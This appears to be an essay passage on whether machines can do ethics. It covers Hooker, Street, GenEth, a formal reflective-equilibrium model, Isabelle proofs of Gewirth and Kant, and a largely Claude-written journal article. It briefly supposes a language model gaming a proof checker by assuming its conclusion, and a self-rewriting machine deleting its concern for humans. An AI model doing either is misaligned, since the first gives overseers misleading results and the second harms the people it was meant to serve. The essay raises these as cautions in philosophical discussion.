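Hooker distinguishes acting from merely behaving. A mosquito's bite has only a biological explanation. When a man holds his breath to stop his hiccups, his behaviour can also be explained by his reasons, which are that hiccups are annoying and he has heard that this works. Hooker counts behaviour as action only if it has both kinds of explanation. A household robot could meet this condition. For example, it might leave the dishes unwashed and explain that its joints are rusting and its mechanic told it to avoid water. Its owner can treat it as an agent even if she could predict everything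 it does from its program.

The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent acts only if its reasons can explain what it does.
2. Reasons can explain what an agent does only if they are coherent.
3. If certain reasons justify an action for one agent, they justify it for every agent to whom they apply.
4. So an agent that acts for certain reasons is choosing the same action for everyone who has those reasons.
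5. If everyone lied whenever it was convenient to deceive someone, nobody would believe the lies, and lying would deceive nobody.
6. So an agent that lies for convenience is choosing a policy that would defeat its own purpose, which makes its reasons incoherent.
7. So an agent that lies for convenience isn't really acting.

Hooker uses similar reasoning to derive duties to respect other agents' autonomy and to promote their happiness. He concludes that all genuine actions are ethical, whether a person or a machine performs them. The argument does not require the agent to have feelings or a human upbringing.

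Critics would deny the step from 3 to 4. A chess player has a reason to take her opponent's queen, because it will help her win. She can accept that he has an equally good reason to take hers without in any sense choosing that he should take it. An egoist can treat all of life this way. He thinks everyone has a reason to pursue their own happiness, and he can pursue his without contradicting himself.

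Street describes a view that would support the egoist. On this view, every reason is a reason for a particular agent and depends on what that agent would value after careful reflection. A machine's reasons might then not be reasons for anyone else.

Hooker's test also seems to rule out innocent behavior. Suppose a man shops at seven in the morning because the supermarket is quiet then. If everyone who wanted a quiet supermarket went at seven, it would be packed. By the reasoning in steps 5 to 7, his trip isn't an action, let alone an ethical one. Hooker handles some hard cases by looking closely at the agent's aim. Someone who lies to protect a refugee only wants to keep the authorities from learning where the refugee is, and lying would still achieve that even if everyone did it and the authorities stopped believing them. It's harder to see how this approach would justify the shopper's trip.

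Even if the argument worked, it would offer little protection against dishonest machines. If a machine spent months planning a fraud, Hooker would have to say that it was not acting autonomously, but its victims would still lose their money. The argument from lying also leaves many moral questions open. If every generation discounted the deaths of later ones, the practice would not defeat itself and could continue indefinitely. Hooker's argument about happiness might count against discounting, since it forbids people to value only their own happiness. But someone could value mainly the happiness of people living around their own time and grant that every other generation has reason to do the same, just as the egoist grants that other individuals have reason to value their own happiness.

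Alan Gewirth tried to prove that morality follows from agency. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) contains no such proof, because its program starts with Kant's basic moral rule as an axiom.

### Street's argument against trusting human intuitions

If reasoning about agency isn't enough, a machine needs another source of moral premises, and human intuitions are the obvious one. Street argues that if moral realism is true, people have no good reason to trust those intuitions.

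Most people think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, that they should return favours, and that they have reason to shun those who harm them. These are the judgements one would expect natural selection to favour. Anyone who thought that being related to somebody was a reason to hurt them would have left few descendants. Street imagines humans evolving more like lions, whose males kill cubs that aren't their own and whose females soon mate with the killers. Such people would probably have had a very different morality. In her account, selection influenced moral beliefs indirectly, by shaping basic tendencies to feel that a situation calls for some response.

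Realists have to explain how this process is related to the moral truth. If it isn't related at all, Street says, relying on moral judgements is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. People might still have ended up with mostly true beliefs, but only by luck. Someone who answered twenty unrelated yes-or-no moral questions by a process that had nothing to do with the truth would have about a 2% chance of getting at least fifteen right.

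People reflect on their moral beliefs and reject some of them, but they can only test moral judgements against other moral judgements, which have the same history. Street compares this to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools.

The alternative is that selection favoured people who could see moral truths, which Street thinks is bad science because a simpler explanation is available. Parents who think they ought to feed their children will have more surviving children than parents who don't, whether or not the belief is true. We don't need moral truths to explain why parents hold this belief, just as we don't need them to explain the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot stove.

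Street concludes that realism is false, but not that most moral beliefs are false. If moral truth depends on people's attitudes, it is no surprise that attitudes shaped by evolution fit it fairly well.

Realists have offered several replies. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (2015), Artiga defends the idea that moral attitudes track moral facts against the three main objections to it. In *Darwin and moral realism* (2011), Skarsaune argues that evolution poses no new problem for realists. If pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad, evolution has led people to many true beliefs by making them like pleasure and dislike pain. If that claim is false, many moral beliefs are false too, and realists should admit it. This may get realists out of a contradiction, but a machine that had to choose its premises would still need to know which case was true.

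*Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) sets out another common response, that the argument proves too much. If it refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief, and it seems crazy to say that what people have reason to believe depends on their attitudes. Street suspects that her argument does extend to reasons for belief. But a difference between the two cases helps her. Someone who misjudged the evidence that a lion was nearby would often have been eaten, so selection would have favoured good judgement about evidence. People who were wrong about morality faced no similar danger unless their mistakes also made them worse at surviving.

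### What a machine would inherit

Language models did not evolve under pressure to survive, but they learn from humans, whose ancestors did. If human moral judgements are mostly wrong, a model that copies them perfectly will make the same mistakes. Training may add new errors, because developers reward answers that human raters like.

Street also says that the problem isn't specific to evolution. Any influence on moral judgement raises it if the influence is large enough and scientists can explain its effects without mentioning moral truths. A language model's training easily meets both conditions. Claude's developers can explain in outline why it calls cruelty wrong by pointing to the text and ratings it was trained on, without assuming that cruelty is wrong. They also know much more about that training than anyone knows about moral life in the Stone Age. A realist who worries about human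 intuitions should therefore worry at least as much about a model's.

Machines might be free of some human biases. Bentham's Bulldog points out that people often neglect the scale of a problem because they can't picture large numbers. A machine might detect that people are hardly more upset by a million deaths than by a thousand, and correct for it. But it could identify this as a bias only if it already assumed that each death matters about as much as the last. That assumption seems right, but the machine would also have learned it from human text.

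A machine trained without human text would not inherit human errors, but it might also have no moral premises. It could learn mathematics and physics from scratch without ever encountering the idea that anything matters.

A machine might acquire some moral premises by living with other agents. Developers could, for example, put thousands of learning systems into a simulated world where those that cooperate do better. Sekatskaya thinks some norms, such as a rule against killing members of one's own group, would probably appear in any society of intelligent agents that need each other. She compares this to the way sharks and dolphins independently evolved similar bodies. If she is right, humans and machines could share parts of morality even if moral realism were false and the machines had never read anything written by humans.

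This does little to support moral realism, because the norms would spread by making cooperation work, whether or not they were true. They would also tend to protect only those who had something to offer. People living in 2526 can't do anything for anyone alive now, so agents who learned their ethics from cooperation might never wonder whether deaths in 2526 matter. Sekatskaya raises the further problem that a machine able to rewrite itself might delete its concern for humans once it no longer needed them.

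### The case for thinking it could be done

Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful, and gives three general reasons to think that machines could become good at philosophy. Two of them are that philosophy is mostly a priori, and that a world with advanced AI would have an enormous amount of intelligence available for designing better ways to do philosophy with AI, including ways nobody has thought of yet.

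The most interesting reason to think a machine could reach moral truths is that humans already know many things they can't verify. Nobody can check that stars still exist after moving out of the observable universe, or that a leprechaun didn't appear in the bedroom two minutes ago and then vanish. Bentham's Bulldog claims to know both, and thinks that philosophers also know less obvious things, such as that average utilitarianism is false. Humans evolved to be clever because it helped them reproduce, and their ability to do philosophy was a by-product. If that ability could arise by accident, people who deliberately build machines to be good at philosophy should be able to do better.

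Street considers a similar idea in her paper, which is that natural selection didn't favour people who could do astrophysics either, yet some people can do it. She answers that grasping independent moral truths would take a sophisticated, specialised ability, which would no more appear by accident than eyes would. This is convincing if moral knowledge requires a special faculty. If it requires only general intelligence, as mathematical knowledge may, then gaining it by accident is much less surprising. But reasoning still needs premises, and Bentham's Bulldog grants that it may not lead to the right moral view unless it starts from the right intuitions.

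The leprechaun is also easier to rule out than a moral theory, because people have tested the methods that rule it out. They have watched many bedrooms and never seen one. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026), Joe Carlsmith points out that methods for finding moral truths never get this kind of feedback. Researchers can find out what people come to agree on, but that doesn't show whether those people are right. Bentham's Bulldog describes several ways around this problem, including a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman to select the systems that reason best about questions whose answers can be checked.

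Bentham's Bulldog's 60% estimate for success in principle is a personal judgement, not a calculation, and has no date attached. Success requires that moral questions have right answers, that thinking can reach them, and that people can build a machine that does so. If each condition were 85% likely given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be about 61%. Someone who thinks there is only an even chance that moral questions have right answers couldn't put success above 50%, however good the machines became.

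One reader commented that a superintelligent AI would tell philosophers that moral realism is false, and that they would refuse to accept it.

### Whether a machine has to feel pain to know that it is bad

Someone who has just burned a hand on a stove feels the pain, and its badness seems obvious. They don't seem to infer it from anything else. If people come to know that pain is bad in this way, a machine that feels nothing lacks the evidence they have.

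Bentham's Bulldog replies that a machine trained on human data would probably pick up human intuitions about pain. This should be enough for many purposes. People born unable to feel physical pain can still know that it is wrong to burn someone, although they have other kinds of suffering to go by. But the reply applies only to machines that learn from humans, not to one that would discover ethics independently. A machine relying on human reports would also have none to consult if asked whether an hour of some new kind of pain was worse than a month of an ordinary headache.

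Bentham's Bulldog also replies that if moral knowledge requires consciousness, people should build conscious AIs and have them do the moral thinking. Perhaps they could, but if a machine had to suffer to understand suffering, its developers would first have to decide, without its help, whether making it suffer was acceptable. They might also struggle to tell whether it was conscious, because a model trained on human text can already describe a toothache convincingly and would presumably do so whether or not it felt anything.

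Street's discussion of pain suggests another answer. She considers the proposal that a pain is a sensation which a creature, without thinking about it, treats as a reason to make the sensation stop. Some patients report that after certain drugs or operations they have the same sensation as before but it no longer bothers them. On this proposal they are no longer in pain, and it would be odd to insist that the sensation was still bad for them. If pain is bad because the creature that has it is trying to get rid of it, a machine could find this out by watching how the creature behaves, such as when a dog with a broken leg whimpers, limps and stops putting weight on the leg.

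Street uses this to argue that even the badness of pain depends on attitudes. Realists can accept much of what she says about pain. Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit, for example, hold that moral facts don't depend on what people believe about them, but they can still accept that pain is bad partly because of how creatures react to it.

It's also unclear how much people learn about morality from being in pain. A man who burns his hand learns that his own pain is bad for him, but not that he ought to care about a stranger's pain, and some people who know what pain is like enjoy causing it. A machine that felt nothing might therefore be worse than people at judging how bad a pain is, but just as able to judge whether other people's pain matters.

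### Whether machines and humans would agree

Lu expects machines to have moral frameworks of their own, because their ethics would not come from empathy or a childhood in a human society. But he thinks they could share the human ability to reflect, which means testing judgements against reasons and counterexamples and revising them when they conflict. He cites evidence that people from different backgrounds can reach similar moral conclusions when they have the same evidence and reason in the same ways. He thinks that if there are universal moral truths, a machine that was good at reflection might come to agree with people about some of them.

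Reflection alone wouldn't guarantee this. Two machines might both start out believing that the date of a death makes no difference and that morality can't require the living to give up nearly everything. These beliefs are hard to combine when the future contains trillions of people. If one machine is slightly more confident of the first belief and the other of the second, they may revise in opposite directions, and both could end up consistent. Humans and machines are more likely to agree if they start from similar judgements and give them similar weight. Models trained on human text probably will start this way, so their agreement with humans is poor evidence that either is right.

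Carlsmith thinks it plausible that much of human ethics depends on contingent facts about human beings. His example is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no single correct way to extend existing moral practices to this case, but people may still want machines to extend them in the way that humans would endorse. Teaching ethics to a machine would then be more like bringing it up in a culture than teaching it mathematics. Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AIs to be able to reason about ethics in a human way, and is more worried about whether they will choose to.

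Lu predicts an "inevitable and ultimate moral divergence" between superintelligent machines and humans. He says that if a machine's ethics became alien or incomprehensible to people, this would be a significant sign that superintelligence had arrived. But such divergence doesn't follow from better moral reasoning. A better mathematician still agrees with everyone else that seven is prime. A machine that reasoned better than people would have to disagree with them only where they were wrong, or where the answer depended on starting points it didn't share.

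Lu doubts that existing metaethical theories would much help people who faced such a machine. Under moral relativism, the truth of moral claims varies with a culture or point of view, so people can recognize that they might have agreed with their opponents if they had grown up among them. But nobody can imagine growing up as a superintelligence. If moral truths are instead universal, the machine would be much more likely than humans to have found them, even if its conclusions were terrible for humans.

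Suppose the machine concluded that pigs matter more than people. A realist who trusted the machine's intuitions would have to take seriously the possibility that it had found a moral truth everyone else had missed. An ideal observer theorist would want to know whether people would agree if they were better informed and less biased in their own favour. An expressivist could understand the machine's reasoning completely, find no mistake in it, and still say the machine was wrong.

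## Programs that derive, balance or prove ethical principles

Before language models could write passable essays on ethics, researchers built programs that each do one part of moral theorising. GenEth derives a principle from verdicts about cases. A computer model of reflective equilibrium adjusts principles and verdicts until they fit together, and proof checkers test whether a moral conclusion follows from its premises. These programs are simple enough for someone to list everything people put into them, which nobody can do for a language model.

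### Learning a principle from verdicts

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, created the program GenEth. They think ethicists agree about many particular cases, including most of those that robots and driverless cars will face, even where nobody has stated the agreement as a rule. *GenEth* (2014) describes how the program derives a rule from an ethicist's answers to questions about one case at a time.

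The ethicist enters a dilemma with two possible actions. She names the morally relevant features, such as harm or respect for someone's autonomy, and rates how strongly each action involves them. GenEth infers a duty to minimise or maximise each feature. It then gives each action a whole-number score on each duty, positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. A case consists of the differences between the two actions' scores and the ethicist's verdict on which action is better.

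A companion paper, *GENETH*, uses the example of a machine that reminds patients to take their medicine. When a patient refuses a dose, the machine can notify whoever oversees the patient's care or keep quiet. In the paper's first case, the patient will be harmed without the dose, and the ethicist says to notify. GenEth records a duty to minimise harm, which notifying satisfies (+1) and keeping quiet violates (−1).

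In the second case, the medicine would only make the patient a little more comfortable, and the ethicist says to keep quiet. Because the better action brings less benefit, GenEth wrongly infers a duty to *minimise* benefit. The ethicist rejects this, so GenEth switches to a duty to maximise benefit. But then keeping quiet does worse on the only duty being considered, and an action can't be better overall without being better in some respect. GenEth therefore prompts her for the missing duty. She answers that keeping quiet respects the patient's autonomy, and she adds autonomy to the first case too.

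In the third case, the medicine would eliminate debilitating symptoms, and the ethicist says to notify. The scores are the same as in the second case but the verdict is the opposite, so GenEth reports a contradiction. The ethicist resolves it by raising the maximum benefit score from 1 to 2. The table shows the score for notifying minus the score for keeping quiet.

| Without the dose, the patient | Minimising harm | Maximising benefit | Respecting autonomy | Verdict |
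|---|---|---|---|---|
| will come to harm | +2 | 0 | −2 | Notify |
| will be slightly less comfortable | 0 | +2 | −2 | Keep quiet |
| will keep debilitating symptoms | 0 | +4 | −2 | Notify |

To generalise, GenEth starts from the useless rule that every action is better than every other. Each verdict tells it that one action beats the other and that the other doesn't beat the first. It raises the minimum scores that the rule demands until the rule gives no wrong answers. When this also excludes a right answer, it adds an alternative clause. After these three cases, the rule makes one action better than another if at least one of these conditions holds:

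- it does better on harm by at least 1
- it does better on benefit by at least 3
- it is at most 1 worse on harm, at most 3 worse on benefit and at most 1 worse on autonomy

In plain English, the machine should notify someone to prevent harm or secure a large benefit, and should otherwise do as the patient wishes. This seems sensible, and it matches a principle that one of the Andersons' earlier programs found, although they had specified which duties that program should use.

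A rule that fits every case so far can still be badly wrong about the next one. GenEth derived a rule from six driving cases under which one action is better than another if it keeps better to the lane, or if it does better at preventing harm to people. Suppose a car can either stay in its lane and hit a child or swerve out of it and miss her. By this rule, each action is better than the other. Anderson and Anderson expect that more cases would refine the rule, and a case about a child in the road would fix this problem. GenEth can prompt the ethicist for a case that involves a neglected combination of duties, but the ethicist has to think of the specific case.

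#### How well GenEth's principles did

Anderson and Anderson tested the principles by giving five ethicists 28 dilemmas about medicine reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and driving. The ethicists' answers matched the program's 123 times out of 140, or 88%. One of the five, the project's own ethicist, agreed with the program every time. Without that ethicist, the figure is 95 out of 112, or 85%. On each dilemma, a majority of the five agreed with the program.

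This agreement is less impressive than it sounds. Each dilemma had two options, so random guessing would match the ethicists about half the time. GenEth had also learned from about 60% of the dilemmas. On those, it repeats the verdict it learned, so the other ethicists were agreeing with a human verdict.

The test also counts agreement with ethicists as success. That is reasonable for a machine meant to carry out a consensus, and Anderson and Anderson say that machines shouldn't make decisions on which ethicists disagree. But if all the ethicists had wrongly discounted future deaths, GenEth would have learned to discount them too and would still have received a perfect score.

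### Reflective equilibrium with numbers

GenEth keeps the ethicist's verdicts unless they contradict each other. Most philosophers think that a good enough principle can be a reason to give up a verdict, which is the idea behind reflective equilibrium. Descriptions of that method have been so vague that some critics doubted there was a definite method to describe. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) answered them with a version a computer can run.

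Their model has a fixed pool of sentences on some topic, together with the negation of each, and a fixed set of arguments that determine which sentences follow from which. A person's commitments, *C*, are the sentences she accepts, and *C*₀ is the set she starts with. Her theory, *T*, is a consistent set of sentences that serve as principles. The model scores her on three things, and 1 is the best possible score on each:

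- **Account (*A*)** measures how well her theory matches her commitments. There is a penalty of 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each implication of the theory that she hasn't accepted.
- **Systematicity (*S*)** measures how much the theory implies with how few principles.
- **Faithfulness (*F*)** measures how close she has stayed to her starting point. There is a penalty of 1 for each initial commitment that she has denied or dropped, and none for new commitments.

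For account and faithfulness, the model adds up the penalties, divides by the number of sentences in the pool (counting a sentence and its negation as one), squares the result and subtracts it from 1. For systematicity, it takes the number of principles after the first, divides by the number of sentences the theory implies, and again squares the result and subtracts it from 1. The overall score is

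*Z* = α_A × *A* + α_S × *S* + α_F × *F*

where the three weights, α_A, α_S and α_F, add up to 1.

The model then alternates between choosing the theory that scores best with the current commitments and choosing the commitments that score best with that theory, stopping when neither step changes anything. Beisbart and colleagues prove that the score never falls and that the process always ends.

#### An example in which the weights decide

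Suppose Anna starts with three beliefs:

- It is better to prevent two deaths in 2526 than one death today.
- It is better to prevent two deaths abroad than one death at home.
- A mother may save her own child instead of two strangers.

The only other sentence in the pool is the principle that people must always save the most lives. It implies the first two beliefs and contradicts the third.

With weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, Anna adopts the principle and concludes that the mother must save the strangers. With weights of 0.45, 0.05 and 0.50, she rejects the principle and keeps all three of her initial beliefs, so her "theory" is just a list of them.

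| Where Anna ends up | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Score with the first weights | Score with the second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The principle, and the mother must save the strangers | 1 | 1 | 0.9375 | 0.994 | 0.969 |
| The list, and the mother may save her child | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.913 | 0.988 |

The principle scores slightly below 1 on faithfulness, at 1 − (1/4)² = 0.9375, because Anna has denied one of her initial beliefs in a pool of four sentences. The list loses more on systematicity, where it scores 1 − (2/4)² = 0.75, because it has two principles after the first and implies four sentences (the three beliefs and the denial of the principle). Under the second weights, Anna could score 0.972 by adopting the principle and inconsistently keeping the belief about the mother, but the list would still score higher.

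So whether Anna thinks a mother may save her own child depends on three weights, and the usual descriptions of reflective equilibrium don't specify what they should be. Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that the method might require certain weights, that the right weights might vary with the topic, or that people might be free to choose their own. If people are free to choose, a machine's designers could determine much of its ethics by setting these weights.

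With weights of 0.42, 0.18 and 0.40, Anna ends up with the principle if the model squares the penalties and with the list if it doesn't. In the *Introduction* to a technical report on the model, Freivogel and Cacean point out that no reason is stated for the squaring.

The process can also miss the best answer. With weights of 0.45, 0.15 and 0.40, Anna stops at the list, which scores 0.963, although the principle would have scored 0.975. To reach the principle, she would have to change her theory and her commitments at the same time, and the model changes only one at a time. In a test with 500 random starting points, Beisbart and colleagues found that the process reached a best-scoring state 95% of the time. *Global Optima and Fixed Points*, a later chapter of the technical report, gives a figure of about 76% for the same model across many more weights and with pools of six to nine sentences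 instead of seven.

All these pools were tiny. At each turn, the model considers every possible theory or every possible set of commitments. Seven sentences can be accepted, rejected or ignored in 2,187 combinations, but a hundred can be in about 5 × 10⁴⁷. A realistic moral theory would need a version that tries only small changes. When the technical report tested such a version, only about a third of the states in which it stopped had the best score.

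#### Whether people would converge

The weights would matter less if people who reflected in this way ended up agreeing. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, ran the model on 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments, with two random starting points for each and the same weights throughout. He looked for full equilibria, which are best-scoring states where the theory implies all of a person's commitments and nothing else. In 2,444 pairs, each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium, and the two equilibria were the same in 648 of those pairs (about 27%).

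Reflection brought people closer together. When Freivogel compared all the pairs that reached full equilibria, the share whose commitments were consistent with each other rose from 7% before reflection to 31% after it.

Freivogel also took 30 sets of arguments and tried every possible starting point. In a typical set, 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, but they produced only 22 different equilibria. Critics who complain that anything goes in reflective equilibrium therefore seem wrong about whole systems of belief. They are right about single sentences, because in all 30 sets every sentence in the pool appeared in some equilibrium, and so did its negation. If real moral beliefs behave like this, someone with strange enough starting beliefs could reflect flawlessly and end up approving of torturing dogs.

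Freivogel doesn't think this discredits the method. The people in his simulations never meet, and people who found that others had reached opposite conclusions would have a reason to reconsider. That is fair, but the model doesn't show that reconsidering would help.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a different model, in which people come across cases one at a time. When a case clashes with someone's principle, she can ignore her intuition, put the case off, change the principle or apply it less strictly. Baumgaertner and Lassiter found it surprisingly hard to get a group to settle on a small number of equilibria. Even people who began with the same principle and had the same intuitions could diverge because they handled the clashes differently.

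All these results come from artificial sentences and arguments, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often real people would agree. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (2024), Freivogel and Cacean tried 576,000 set-ups but couldn't draw any general conclusion about how well the model performs, because so much depended on details such as the weights and the number of sentences. Still, the simulations cast doubt on the hope that machines would converge on one ethics just by making their beliefs coherent.

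### Checking a moral proof

A proof checker such as Isabelle or Lean takes premises, a conclusion and a chain of steps, all in a formal language. It does no weighing and accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules. If it accepts the proof, the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Related tools search for proofs, or for a possible situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

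#### Gewirth's argument

Alan Gewirth's attempt to prove that morality follows from agency is a good candidate for such treatment, because it is long and philosophers have argued for decades about whether it works. In outline, it asks each agent to reason like this:

1. I act for purposes, so I regard my purposes as good.
2. Whatever my purposes are, I need freedom and well-being to pursue them.
3. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as good.
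4. So I must hold that other people ought not to interfere with them, which is to claim a right to them.
5. My only ground for claiming this right is that I am an agent, so I must accept that every agent has it.

Gewirth concluded that everyone must respect other people's freedom and well-being as well as their own, and he called this the Principle of Generic Consistency. *Safety without alignment* (2023) argues that if his reasoning is sound, the principle binds any artificial agent that can reason and act for a purpose.

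In *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018) wrote the argument out in Isabelle/HOL, a version of Isabelle for higher-order logic. This logic allows general statements about properties as well as things. Isabelle accepted their proof, and in April 2019 they added a proof of a stronger version of the principle.

Standard higher-order logic has no special symbols for "ought" and "I", so Fuenmayor and Benzmüller couldn't simply type in Gewirth's sentences. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) explains how they defined such words in terms that higher-order logic already has. For example, "It ought to be that everyone is free" becomes a claim about which possible situations are ideal. For "ought", they adapted a logic by José Carmo and Andrew Jones that can express conditional duties, such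 as that someone who breaks a promise ought to apologise, without implying that anyone ought to break a promise. For "I", they used the philosopher David Kaplan's theory of words whose reference depends on who is speaking.

The English argument also has gaps that a sympathetic reader would accept but a proof checker won't. The most notorious is between "my freedom is good" and "others ought not to interfere with it." The formal version fills this gap with explicit premises. One is that if an agent must regard something as good, and it is possible, then it ought to be the case. Another is that if something ought to be the case, it also ought to be possible. Interference would make an agent's freedom impossible, so nobody ought to interfere.

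An egoist would deny the first of these premises. Like the chess player in the objection to Hooker, she can value her own success without thinking that anyone else ought to allow it. Although the formal proof doesn't refute her, it shows her which premise to reject, which most readers of Gewirth could not have done.

A different logic might also change the result, such as one designed to represent who brings something about. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019), which includes the Gewirth proof as a case study, leaves the use of such logics for future work. They would be worth trying, since the egoist's complaint is that the argument ignores whose "ought" is at issue.

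#### Kant's rule as an axiom

Lavanya Singh's *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) also uses Isabelle and Carmo and Jones's logic. The paper's axiom is Kant's rule that people should act only on maxims they could will everyone to follow, and the program works out what the rule forbids.

A maxim consists of the circumstances, the act and the goal. For example, a man who is short of money (the circumstances) might falsely promise to repay a loan (the act) to get cash (the goal). Singh follows the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's reading of Kant, on which a maxim is wrong if the act would no longer achieve the goal once everyone in those circumstances did it. Someone has to tell the program that nobody would believe such promises if everyone made them falsely. Isabelle can then prove that the man must not make the false promise.

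Singh's rule also needed a repair, because it led to a contradiction when it covered empty maxims, such as eating breakfast in order to eat breakfast when one is already eating it. Singh restricted the rule to maxims whose circumstances don't already guarantee the act or the goal. This is a small philosophical discovery that a reader of Kant could easily have missed.

The verdict still depends on how someone describes the maxim. Hooker's test seemed to rule out the trip of the man who shops at seven to avoid the crowds. If he enters his maxim as "shop at seven", Singh's program should forbid it too, but if he enters it as "shop whenever the supermarket is quietest", it might pass, because everyone's trips would spread out over the day. Kant scholars have long argued about how to describe maxims, and users of Singh's program have to decide that themselves.

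#### Why a valid proof leaves the premises open

A valid proof can show someone that her moral beliefs conflict, but she still has to decide which to give up. Anna, for example, believes that people must always save the most lives, and also that a mother may save her own child instead of two strangers. From either belief, one can prove in a single step that the other is false, and any proof checker would accept both proofs.

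The same is true of Gewirth's argument. A machine that didn't care about people could check the proof, agree that it is valid, and reject a premise. This wouldn't make the machine irrational unless every agent has to accept the premises, and Isabelle can't check whether they do.

A checked proof usually ends an argument in mathematics because people mostly agree on the axioms, but in ethics the premises are often what people were arguing about. A checked moral proof can still help by showing that a conclusion follows from premises people already accept, or that those premises have awful implications.

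#### Adding a language model

Fuenmayor, Benzmüller and Singh had to translate the moral arguments into formal logic themselves. Language models could do much more of this translation, as they already do in mathematics. A model could translate an argument, send it to a proof checker such as Lean, read the error messages and try again until the checker accepts the proof. Pensatura's prototype uses Lean on formalized arguments.

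A model could easily get a proof accepted by assuming what it was supposed to prove. Asked to prove that lying is wrong, it could define a lie as a false statement that one ought not to make. Lean would accept the proof, but the proof would be worthless. Subtler versions would be hard to spot in an argument with fifty definitions. A model that kept adding premises until Lean accepted the proof could also end up adding the claim in dispute.

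So someone has to check that "lie", "harm" and "ought" mean the same in the formal version as in the original. People could leave this to a second model, but they would then be relying on its judgement about meaning, and the proof wouldn't show that judgement to be correct.

### What people still supply

| Program | What people supply | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| GenEth | The dilemmas, the relevant features, their scores and the verdicts | Finds contradictions and generalises from the verdicts |
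| The model of reflective equilibrium | The sentences, the arguments that connect them, the starting beliefs and the weights | Adjusts the theory and the beliefs to each other |
| The Gewirth proof in Isabelle | The premises, the definitions and the main steps | Checks the steps and helps to fill in details |
| Singh's Kantian program | Kant's rule, a reading of it, the maxim and the relevant facts | Proves what the rule forbids |

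The programs successfully automate the parts of ethics that depend on consistency. GenEth detected a contradiction between two verdicts, and Isabelle rejects any proof with a gap. People supply nearly everything that makes the result *ethics*, such as the judgement that a patient's autonomy matters at all.

A language model could now fill in most of the middle column by writing the dilemmas, scoring their features, giving the verdicts and choosing the weights, so GenEth could run without an ethicist. But GenEth flags only verdicts that conflict. If the model consistently gave too little weight to patients' autonomy, GenEth would turn its verdicts into a clear, consistent principle with the same flaw.

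## What language models have produced in moral philosophy

Language models can write philosophy articles, unlike GenEth, which produces rules, or Isabelle, which checks proofs. In the summer of 2026, *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article that Claude had mostly written. The journal is among the most respected in moral and political philosophy, so this is probably the best evidence so far that a machine can do professional work in the field. Its strength depends on what Claude did and why the journal accepted the article.

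### How Goldstein and Claude wrote the article

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, submitted the article. He later said in *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, a post at Daily Nous, that he worked with Claude the way "a heavy-handed supervisor" in some fields works with a PhD student. He supplied the thesis, focused the topic, developed some of the arguments, edited some of the writing, corrected some errors and approved the drafts, and Claude did the rest.

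A PhD student who did that much would normally expect to be a co-author. The journal listed Goldstein as the only author and mentioned Claude in the acknowledgments. Jason Brennan, the journal's editor in chief, explained by email that the publisher, Wiley, doesn't allow AI systems to be listed as authors, according to Svensson's (2026) Swedish opinion piece *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?* ("Should philosophers use more AI?"). Goldstein did include a report on how he and Claude had worked, the sort of record Loi wants authors to publish. In a statement that Linacre quotes, Brennan said it was reasonable to ask whether journals should require more prominent disclosure.

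Here is how the work divides among the steps of ethical inquiry:

| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Goldstein, who supplied the thesis and focused the topic |
| Gathering cases and building the theory | Goldstein developed some of the arguments, and Claude developed the others and wrote most of the text |
| Testing | Goldstein corrected some of the errors |
| Judging the result | Goldstein approved the drafts, and the journal accepted the article |
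| Accepting it and acting on it | The readers, if they find it convincing |

Claude did most of the work in the second row, and people did most of the rest. The article is therefore far from fully automated, even though a machine wrote most of the words.

Goldstein's article shows that Claude can help to defend a thesis well enough for a good journal, but it doesn't show that Claude can choose a thesis worth defending, which matters more here. Claude could write a good case that governments should stop discounting future deaths, and it could probably write a good case for the opposite too. In the same way, a barrister's ability to argue persuasively for either side doesn't show that she can tell who is guilty. To test whether Claude can choose a thesis worth defending, someone would have to let it choose.

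Goldstein's approval matters too. Suppose a model wrote one publishable draft in twenty, and a philosopher threw away the other nineteen. The journal's editors would see only the good draft and might reasonably conclude that the model was excellent. Without the philosopher, they would receive all twenty drafts, with no sign of which one to read. Nobody has published a success rate for Claude, and it may do much better than one in twenty, but a single successful article can't show how often it would succeed alone.

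The corrections are less of a problem. Human authors also make mistakes, and colleagues and referees catch some of them. A second model could probably catch some too, although two models trained on similar text might miss the same errors.

### Why the journal published it

Acceptance by a journal like this one is normally strong evidence that an article is good. It is somewhat weaker evidence here because, according to Linacre, the editors published the article partly to start a debate about what journals and scholarship are for. They presumably wouldn't have published a terrible article for this purpose, but they may have been more willing to publish a decent one.

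By late September, Goldstein's post at Daily Nous had more than 340 comments. Svensson describes some commenters as delighted and others as ready to quit their jobs and move to the forest, where they could write by hand and never hear of language models again. Many complained that the article was wordy, complicated and clumsy. A more general complaint was that AI can only put old ideas into new words.

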